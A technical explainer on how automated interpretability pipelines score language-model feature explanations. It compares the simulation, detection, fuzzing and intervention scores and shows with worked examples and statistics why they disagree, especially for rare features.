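# Why simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention scores disagree about automated feature explanations

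## Features, explanations and the pipeline that scores them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another. An explainer, usually a large language model, reads passages on which some internal quantity is high and writes a short explanation of what that quantity represents, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A scorer, also a language model, then makes predictions from the explanation, and the explanation's score measures how successful those predictions are. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in May 2023, along with explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

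Other groups have since devised scores that take less compute or work differently, and the scores do not always agree. An explanation, a method of writing explanations, or a whole collection of internal quantities can do well on one score and badly on another.

### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every token, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. A neuron is one fixed position in one of these lists. Its value changes from token to token, so a researcher can gather the passages where it is high and look for what they have in common.

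The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so that any single neuron takes part in many combinations. This works tolerably well as long as few concepts occur at once.

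Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two kinds of context.

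A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing after the fact. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations, and it has two parts. The encoder multiplies the list of activations **x** by learned weights, adds a learned constant and sets every negative result to zero, which leaves one number *f*ᵢ(**x**) for each of the SAE's units. The decoder holds one fixed direction **d**ᵢ per unit, a list as long as the original, and tries to rebuild the input as a weighted sum:

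$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant. Training penalizes the error of this reconstruction and also the total size of the *f*ᵢ, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero at any given token. There are usually many more units than there were numbers in **x**, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit is a feature, and all the features of one SAE make up its dictionary. (A neuron counts as a feature too in what follows: it is also a single number that one can read or change.)

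Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and studied one of 4,096 closely. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest never became active.

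### One feature, three steps

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the pipeline with a feature related to going back.

The first step is to collect passages. Paulo and colleagues ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. This record gives each feature's frequency, which is the share of passages that activate it at least once, and its activation density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. Both are usually very small. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active in the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. For the example feature, the recorded passages include fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle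 back" and "were forced to retreat".

Next, the explainer reads some of these passages and writes its explanation. In Paulo and colleagues' main setup, the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. It described the example feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

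The scorer then receives the explanation and some new text fragments, and predicts which of them activate the feature. In the published illustration, it answers yes to "We needed to go back-to", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", and no to "baritone Christopher Dylan" and "except for students entering". A program compares such answers with the recorded activations over many more than five passages, and the score is the rate of agreement. The fragments must be ones the explainer has not seen, because it can fit its wording to the examples it was given. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) requires any such evaluation to keep the two sets of text separate.

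If the explainer had stopped at "words for returning", the scorer would have had little reason to accept the game species. The looser phrase about a shift in position covers them, but it may also cover many passages on which the feature is inactive. Whether that lowers a score depends on which passages the test contains and how it counts mistakes.

### What the scores are for

Nobody can check explanations by hand at this scale. Spending one minute on each feature of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take a person about 64 years without a break. When the research group EleutherAI compared explainers in July 2024, its language models explained 350 features, while its human volunteer explained 35. The group estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

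Users can use a single feature's score to decide whether to trust its explanation. Some features may have no short description, and Paulo and colleagues want the pipeline to flag these with a low score so that a confident-sounding explanation doesn't hide the problem. Scores can also be used to choose among several candidate explanations. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that the research lab Transluce produced its public explanations of Llama 3.1 neurons this way, generating several per neuron and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

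Researchers average the same scores over many features to compare explainers, prompts, ways of choosing example passages, and dictionaries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats this averaging as a separate stage of the pipeline, after explanation and scoring. According to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, researchers often compare a new SAE with older ones by how well their feature explanations score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes interpretability evaluation in practice as relying mostly on such pipelines.

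One reason for this reliance is that researchers have no better measure of a dictionary's quality. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for most neural networks, and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy and called it imperfect. An average explanation score is closer to measuring what people want from a dictionary, but it depends on how well the explainer and scorer perform as well as on the quality of the features. A dictionary of sensible features could score badly because the explainer described them poorly.

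### The statistics behind the scores

EleutherAI proposes to treat an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Its example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scorer armed with the broad explanation judges 1,000 passages, of which 100 activate the feature:

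| | Feature active | Feature not active |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer answers yes | 90 | 180 |
| Scorer answers no | 10 | 720 |

Recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer correctly identifies, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct, here 90 of 270, or 0.33. A broad explanation tends to have high recall and low precision, and a narrow one tends to have the reverse. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that some papers treat the explanation as the truth and the feature as the prediction, which swaps precision and recall.

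Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. In the table these shares are 0.90 and 0.80, so balanced accuracy is 0.85. Averaging them prevents a scorer from getting a high score by rejecting every passage. Such a scorer would be right on 90% of these passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as coin flipping.

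Some scorers give a graded answer, such as a probability, instead of yes or no. For these scorers, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The Pearson correlation suits predictions of strength. For real activations *a* and predicted activations *â*, taken token by token, it is

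$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(\hat a-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat a-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it unchanged, so a scorer need not know the feature's units, only where the feature is relatively strong and relatively weak.

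### Steering, and the other half of a feature

Researchers can also change a feature's value as well as read it. In steering, they raise or lower the value while the model generates text, and the later layers compute with the altered state. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They also steered a feature that is active on errors in code. At three times the feature's maximum, the model wrote an invented error message after a correct program. At a strongly negative value, it followed a faulty program with the output that the program would have produced without the bug. Researchers have to judge how strongly to steer, since a weak change may have no visible effect and a very strong one can ruin the text.

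For the bridge and the code errors, steering had the effect one would have guessed from the activating text, but it need not. The text determines a feature's activation, and the activation helps determine what the model writes next. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore distinguish input-based explanations, which describe the function from the text to the feature's activation, from output-based explanations, which describe the function from the activation to the model's output, given the rest of the model's state.

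OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its method explained neurons only as a function of the input text. In its example, the explanation "active on periods" could fit either a neuron that signals that the next word should begin with a capital letter or one that counts sentences.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it pushes the model toward the concept of war. Together, the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs suggest trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars, which neither would suggest alone. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks, from which its explainer could infer very little. The feature's effect on outputs was more informative, since it promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself".

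Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores are input-based because the scorer predicts where the feature is active, by token in simulation, by passage in detection and by marked words in fuzzing. The intervention score is output-based and grades an explanation against text that the model generates under steering. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) drew an early version of this distinction. Its observational mode tests whether a neuron is active on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text, and its intervention mode tests whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept.

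It is less clear whether one explanation should pass both input-based and output-based tests. Bricken and colleagues ask that a feature's effects be interpretable and consistent with the conditions that activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues agree that an ideal explanation would cover both what activates a feature and what the feature affects, but they allow that this may take two explanations. If they are right, input-based and output-based scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders without either score being wrong.

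## How each score is computed and what it rewards

EleutherAI's example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" makes the scores easier to compare. OpenAI has found a similar "don't stop" neuron. It credits one of its researchers, Leo Gao, with the discovery and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

The broad explanation is again "the word *stop*". The negation explanation, "*stop* after a negation", is nearly right, but it also covers "can't stop" and "never stop", where the feature's activation is zero. The calculations below assume a scorer that applies each explanation literally and without error, which no real scorer does.

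### Simulation

The simulation score comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2. Its scorer, the simulator, predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The prompt contains the explanation, some worked examples from other neurons and a remark that most activations will be 0. The test passage follows, one token per line, with "unknown" in place of each activation. At each "unknown", a program reads the probability that the simulator assigns to each whole number from 0 to 10 and uses the weighted average as the prediction, so the simulator doesn't have to generate any text. With 20% on 0, 50% on 8 and 30% on 10, the prediction is 7.

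The program then pools the tokens of all the test passages and computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. Averaging a separate correlation for each passage would give a different number. If the feature is never active on a passage, that passage's correlation would be undefined, because its real activations don't vary. With pooling, the passage still contributes tokens for which the prediction should be low.

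According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, OpenAI's scores rest on only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five sampled at random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to SAE features. They cut a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and showed GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activations. They then scored its explanation on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, only 640 tokens in all.

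They used the mixture because a random sample of this size would probably contain strong activations for only the most common features. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give another reason. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it responds to, and the passages with the strongest activations at least show how the method would do if that problem were solved.

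The mixture also limits which mistakes the score can catch. Say the test for the "stop" feature has five active tokens among its 640, one in each top passage and all equally strong. If "stop" occurs nowhere else in the ten passages, the two explanations lead to identical predictions and both score 1. If there are *k* other occurrences of "stop", the broad explanation leads the simulator to mark those as well, and the correlation becomes

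$$r = \sqrt{\frac{5}{5+k}\cdot\frac{635-k}{635}}$$

One wrongly marked "stop" lowers the correlation to 0.91, and five lower it to 0.70, even though half of the predicted activations are then wrong. The first fraction is the precision and the other is close to 1, so the correlation is roughly the square root of the precision. EleutherAI calls simulation biased toward recall because of this leniency. A simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation.

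Stray occurrences will also be rare. If one random passage in a thousand contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, the chance that any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes this argument about a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation has a precision of 0.5 on a test that samples both years equally, but its simulation score will almost always be perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues also report that top-and-random sampling fails their sanity checks.

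Simulation also grades activation strength, which detection and fuzzing ignore. Suppose the feature reached 10 on the three tokens after "don't" and only 4 on the two after "won't". Neither explanation mentions the difference, so both scores would drop, but only from 1 to 0.93, because most of the credit still comes from finding the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues argue that this holds for SAE features in general, because they are zero on almost all tokens. A predictor that output zero when a feature was off and the feature's average active value when it was on would capture most of the variance.

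OpenAI considers an explanation with a score of 0.8 or more to capture most of what the neuron does on its top-activating text, at least as GPT-4 judges it. The qualification "top-activating" is important because Cunningham and colleagues got significantly lower scores when they scored explanations on random fragments alone.

Correlation was itself a substitute for something more expensive. In ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the paper's gold standard, a program runs the model with the neuron's real values replaced by the simulated ones and checks how much the next-token predictions change:

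$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}$$

*m*(*x*) stands for the model's predictions on text *x*, *s*(*x*) for the simulated activations of neuron *n*, and *μ* for the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. A score of 1 means that replacing the real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means that it changes them as much as replacing the real activations with *μ* does. OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute for this score.

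Ablation scoring uses the model's output, but it still grades a description of inputs. A simulator that predicted the "stop" feature's activations exactly would get a perfect ablation score without any information about what the feature does. Both versions reward explanations that would let a reader reconstruct the activation token by token.

### Detection

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five short passages in shuffled order. The prompt presents the explanation as a feature of text, such as "male pronouns", and asks which passages have it. The scorer answers with a list of ones and zeros, and doesn't have to say where in a passage the feature is active. A program can also read the probabilities behind the answers to see how certain the scorer was.

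Because the answers are so short, the test can include many passages, with both weak and strong activations. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, and 100 non-activating ones. EleutherAI's earlier version used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, with balanced accuracy to correct for the imbalance. An explanation that fits only the strongest passages can score well on top-and-random simulation but worse on this test.

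The non-activating passages, or negatives, are usually a random sample. For the "stop" feature, let the 100 activating passages all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", so that the scorer accepts every one of them under either explanation. Balanced accuracy then depends entirely on the negatives:

| 100 negatives | "the word *stop*" | "*stop* after a negation" |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages, none containing "stop" | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
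| Passages with "stop" but no negation before it | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| Passages with "stop", 20 of which read "can't stop" or "never stop" | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 |

The broad explanation's score falls from perfect to chance even though neither its wording nor the feature changes. At the rate assumed earlier, one stray "stop" per thousand passages, a random set of 100 negatives has a 90% chance of containing none, and a single one would lower the score only to 0.995.

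Paulo and colleagues concede that most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and that random negatives are too varied to show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. One remedy is to draw the negatives from passages that activate similar features, meaning those with decoder directions that point nearly the same way. EleutherAI tried this but reported the results only in an appendix, because its method didn't fully account for similar features being active together.

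Detection scores an explanation by how well it classifies passages, so an explanation can score well even if it names the wrong word. A third explanation of the "stop" feature could be "the words *don't* and *won't*". Every activating passage contains one of them. If 5 of the 100 random negatives do too, balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. But someone who relied on that explanation would expect the feature to be active one token too early, and on many sentences that have nothing to do with stopping.

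### Fuzzing

Fuzzing catches this kind of error. The scorer again reads the explanation and five passages, but now some tokens in each passage are enclosed in markers. It must decide whether every marked token fits the explanation. In correctly marked passages, the marked tokens are those on which the feature was active. To make the incorrectly marked passages, EleutherAI took activating passages and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens. The number marked equaled the average number of active tokens per passage. Its test had 70 items, with five correctly marked and two incorrectly marked for each tenth of the activation distribution.

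Given the explanation "the words *don't* and *won't*", the scorer would reject the correct marks, which are all on "stop". It would also reject the incorrect marks, except where a random mark landed on "don't" or "won't". Balanced accuracy would be about 0.5, compared with 0.975 for detection.

Random marks do not separate the broad explanation from the negation explanation. The correct marks fit both, and the incorrect ones fall on words such as "the" or "Tuesday", so both explanations score 1. A stricter test would change "don't stop" to "please stop" and leave "stop" marked. A scorer given the broad explanation would accept that mark, and the explanation's score would again fall to 0.5. EleutherAI suggests similar edits, such as replacing active tokens with inactive synonyms or rewriting the context around them. Its own scorer did badly at spotting even the random marks, and EleutherAI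 thought the task might be too hard.

Fuzzing is similar to simulation, since for a sparse feature both mainly test whether the scorer can identify the active tokens. Fuzzing is easier because the scorer only judges tokens that are already marked, while the simulator has to find the active tokens among all the others. Fuzzing therefore rewards explanations that let a reader check whether a marked token is active.

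Such an explanation may still be useless for picking out the passages that activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on "is" only in certain formal sentences, and its explanation is "the word *is*". The explanation scores well on fuzzing because the marked words match it. It scores poorly on detection because so many passages contain "is" that the scorer accepts almost any of them. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend running both tests.

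### What the input-based scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with an open model and a closed one as scorer:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
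| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The all-at-once method, which uses the "unknown" placeholders, needs the scorer's probabilities at positions inside the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models did not make these available. Cunningham and colleagues simulated with GPT-3.5 because the public interface to GPT-4 returned no probabilities. Without probabilities inside the prompt, a researcher has to predict token by token, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

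The cost gap may be even wider in practice. Llama and Claude produced similar detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations, but Claude achieved higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it fairer to compare the cost of detection and fuzzing on Llama with the cost of simulation on Claude. By that comparison, simulation costs roughly 50 times as much when done all at once and more than 300 times as much when done token by token. Researchers who use simulation usually save money by testing on very few passages, so each feature's score depends heavily on which passages they draw.

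### Intervention

To compute a feature's intervention score, Paulo and colleagues first take 30 passages that activate the feature and cut each one off right after the first token on which the feature is active. The model then continues each shortened passage for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a fixed amount added to the feature's value at the last token of the shortened passage and every token after it.

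The scorer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, reads the resulting text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". A program then measures how probable the scorer finds the explanation as the next words. The score is the average gain from steering:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big]$$

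Here *z* is the explanation, *x* a prompt, *i* a steered text and *g* a clean one. In practice, Paulo and colleagues sample one steered and one clean text per prompt. With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means that steering typically makes the explanation about 7.4 times as probable. The score subtracts the explanation's log-probability after clean text because a long or oddly worded explanation is improbable after any text, and only the difference reflects the feature.

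Suppose steering the "stop" feature makes the model write phrases like "keep going" and "until the end". The scorer might give the explanation "the word *stop*" a log-probability of −9 after both clean and steered text, and "*stop* after a negation" −15 after both, so both intervention scores would be 0. The log-probability of "encouragement to persist" might rise from −14 after clean text to −11 after steered text, for a score of 3, which means it is about 20 times as probable after steered text. That explanation would do poorly in a detection test whose negatives included pep talks without the word "stop".

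The feature's definition doesn't determine this outcome, because the effect depends on the decoder direction and the later layers. Two features could be active on the same tokens, with one promoting "until" and the other suppressing "sign". The same input-based explanation would be right for both, but any output-based explanation could be right for at most one. The explanation "the word *stop*" would score well if the feature's effect happened to match its input. This score rewards predicting the feature's effects, so describing the activating text accurately doesn't raise it by itself.

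The strength of the intervention has to be under control as well. A large enough push can make a model repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Such text is easy to describe, so *S* would be high even for a meaningless feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, and define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's clean and steered predictions for the next token:

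$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

KL divergence measures how much worse the steered model is than the clean model, on average, at predicting tokens drawn from the clean model's predictions. It is 0 if the two models' predictions agree, and it grows as steering lowers the probability of tokens that the model would otherwise expect. If the clean model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the steered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

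Adding the same amount to two features could barely affect the output for one and severely disrupt it for the other, so a program searches for the amount that brings each feature within 10% of a target divergence. This equalizes the size of the disturbance, but the text may still not make sense.

These steps must be repeated for each feature and each strength, whereas the input-based scores use one recording of activations for the whole dictionary. The explanations being scored usually differ too. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the explainer for the intervention score saw the tokens whose probability steering had raised the most on ten further prompts, and was not asked to describe the text that activates the feature. Comparing a feature's fuzzing score with its intervention score in that experiment therefore means comparing two explanations as well as two tests.

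### Related scores

Two cheaper scores from Paulo and colleagues also use AUROC to measure how well activating passages are ranked above non-activating ones. For the embedding score, a small model of 400 million parameters converts the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers, which are used to rank the passages by their similarity to the explanation. Scoring 100,000 features this way costs about $50. This similarity mostly reflects shared subject matter, so the score may work poorly for explanations about grammar, such as "*stop* after a negation".

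The surprisal score reverses the direction of the intervention score and measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage:

$$\log p(x\mid z) - \log p(x\mid \tilde z)$$

Here *x* is the passage and *z̃* is a fixed dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". The gain should be larger for activating passages than for non-activating ones.

Other tests have a language model write new sentences from the explanation, then check whether those sentences activate the feature. EleutherAI asks for ten sentences and counts how many activate it. A model asked for sentences with "stop" will write mostly about buses and traffic, so the broad explanation fails this test even though it passed detection with random negatives. The test measures recall poorly. If the model wrote only sentences with "don't stop", the explanation would get full marks, and the test wouldn't show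 that the feature also responds to "won't stop".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use an easier standard. A model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and a program records the highest activation in each. The explanation passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five. For example, suppose a feature fires only on "don't stop" and the explanation is "the word *stop*". If one of the first five sentences contains "don't stop" and reaches an activation of 10, while the other nine sentences stay at 0, the averages are 2 and 0, and the explanation passes.

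*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. GPT-3.5 lists 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and puts each into a sentence. If some of these don't activate the neuron, the explanation is too broad. A search through a large corpus then finds strings that do activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each fits the explanation. Strings that don't fit show that the explanation is too narrow. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

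The same paper's causal test copies a neuron's value from one input to another. The model processes "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron set to the value it had for a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model should output the year after that other year.

In their output-based test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steer the model with the feature in question and, separately, with two random features. For each feature, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths set by KL divergence, writing up to 25 tokens each time. A judge model then reads the explanation and the three sets of twelve texts, and picks the set that matches. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. Because the judge only has to find the best match of three, the explanation "the word *stop*" could be matched correctly to texts about persistence if the other sets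 were about chemistry and football, even though it might get no credit under the intervention score.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine four measures, three of them input-based:

- Clarity compares the feature's activations on sentences that a model writes from the explanation with its activations on random natural text.
- Responsiveness uses only natural passages, drawn from the highest activations and from lower levels. A model rates whether each expresses the described concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the partly rated ones drop out. The question is whether activations are higher where the concept is present.
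- Purity uses the same rated passages but penalizes strong activations on passages without the concept. It is the average precision, found by going down the list from the strongest activation and averaging the precision at each point where recall rises.
- Faithfulness is output-based. It takes the share of continuations that express the concept, at the steering setting where that share is highest, and compares it with the share when the feature is at zero.

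Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so guessing scores 0. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that are low whenever the concept is present. Faithfulness is

$$\frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where **R** lists the shares at the various settings and *R*₀ is the share at zero. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations at zero and in 46% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.36/0.9, or 0.4. Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Puri and colleagues don't hold the KL divergence fixed, and they acknowledge that they do not check whether the steered text remains grammatical. They also note that the measure is a poor fit for neurons that suppress a concept.

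One of their examples, a real counterpart of the "stop" feature, responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, as expected when strongly activating passages contain the word and most other text does not. Clarity is low because the description is too vague for a model to write sentences that activate the feature.

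## Mathematical analysis: how rare and dense features bias the scores

In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 passages, a rare feature is active on 100 passages, and its explanation fits those and 100 others. A dense feature is active on 20,000, and its explanation fits those and 20,000 others. Both explanations are too broad by a factor of two. A scorer that applies either explanation without error accepts every activating passage, so recall is 1, but half of the passages it accepts don't activate the feature, so precision is 0.5.

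| | Rare feature | Dense feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 100 | 20,000 |
| Passages that fit the explanation | 200 | 40,000 |
| Non-activating passages that the scorer rejects | 99,800 of 99,900 | 60,000 of 80,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.875 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.61 |

F1 is the same for both because it ignores the passages that the scorer correctly rejects. Balanced accuracy divides the wrong yes answers by the number of non-activating passages, which is enormous for a rare feature. If γ is the feature frequency, an explanation that fits twice as many passages as it should lowers balanced accuracy from 1 by

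$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

and gives a correlation of

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

As γ shrinks, the loss in balanced accuracy vanishes, while the correlation settles at 0.71.

Worse explanations of the rare feature also score well. One that fits 10,000 passages, a hundred times too many, has a precision of 0.01 but a balanced accuracy of 0.95, still higher than the dense feature's 0.875. Explanations that are too narrow score lower, since missing half of the activating passages reduces balanced accuracy to 0.75 at any feature frequency. For the rare feature, missing two activating passages lowers balanced accuracy by 0.01, while wrongly accepting 900 passages lowers it by only 0.0045. Choosing the candidate with the highest balanced accuracy therefore tends to favor broad explanations for rare features.

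Computing F1 on the usual detection sample does not solve the problem. As with the stray occurrences of "stop" earlier, a random set of 100 negatives usually contains none of the rare feature's 100 wrongly accepted passages, so F1 comes out as 1. If we weighted the sample to match the corpus, each negative would count as 999 passages, and a single wrong yes would lower the estimated precision from 1 to 100/1,099, or 0.09. A test of this size therefore cannot give a precision near the true 0.5. Catching ten of the wrongly accepted passages would take about 10,000 random negatives.

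The same effect distorts comparisons of dictionaries. Suppose that every explanation in two dictionaries is twice as broad as it should be. One dictionary has only features like the rare one, while a quarter of the other's features are like the dense one and the rest are like the rare one. Their average balanced accuracies are 0.9995 and 0.968, although F1 is 0.67 for every explanation in both. If both dictionaries have only rare features, neither gets much of an advantage, because doubling an explanation's breadth lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.005 at a frequency of 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. But for the same reason, a dictionary with exact explanations scores barely higher than one whose explanations are twice as broad as they should be.

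Passage length also affects frequency. If a feature were active on 1% of tokens, independently at each token, 28% of 32-token passages and 92% of 256-token passages would contain at least one active token. Real activations often cluster, which lowers these shares, but the same feature can still have quite different frequencies in two studies that use different passage lengths.

### Removing and adding labels

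Oikarinen and colleagues made a more general version of this comparison. They first put 19 published evaluation methods into a common form, in which a metric computes a score from two lists. One list holds the feature's activation on each input, and the other records whether the explanation's concept is present there. The methods differ in the metric, the source of the concept labels (a labeled dataset, human raters, a model or generated inputs), the unit (a whole input, a pixel or a token) and the choice of inputs.

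A common kind of human study measures only recall. Raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the explanation fits them. For a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats, "animal" would get full marks even though it is too broad. Precision would also give full marks to "dog", which is too narrow. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that have both the activation and the concept by the number that have at least one, so it reaches 1 only for "pet".

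Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests. The missing-labels test randomly erases half of a neuron's correct concept labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, which imitates one that is too broad. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, should fall by more than 0.001 in each test. A metric passes if its score falls this much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from eight settings in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

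| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Fail with extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, Pearson correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Fail with missing labels | Precision, mean activation difference, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation with either kind of sampling |
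| Borderline | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Spearman correlation is the correlation between ranks. The inverse metrics treat the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. F1 and IoU are counted separately among the 18 metrics, but they always rank explanations the same way because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU).

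The simulated neurons show how the failures depend on frequency. With extra labels, the scores fell by these amounts:

| Neuron active on | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation, uniform sampling | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% of inputs | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.478 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.147 | 0.334 |
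| 0.01% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.146 | 0.333 |

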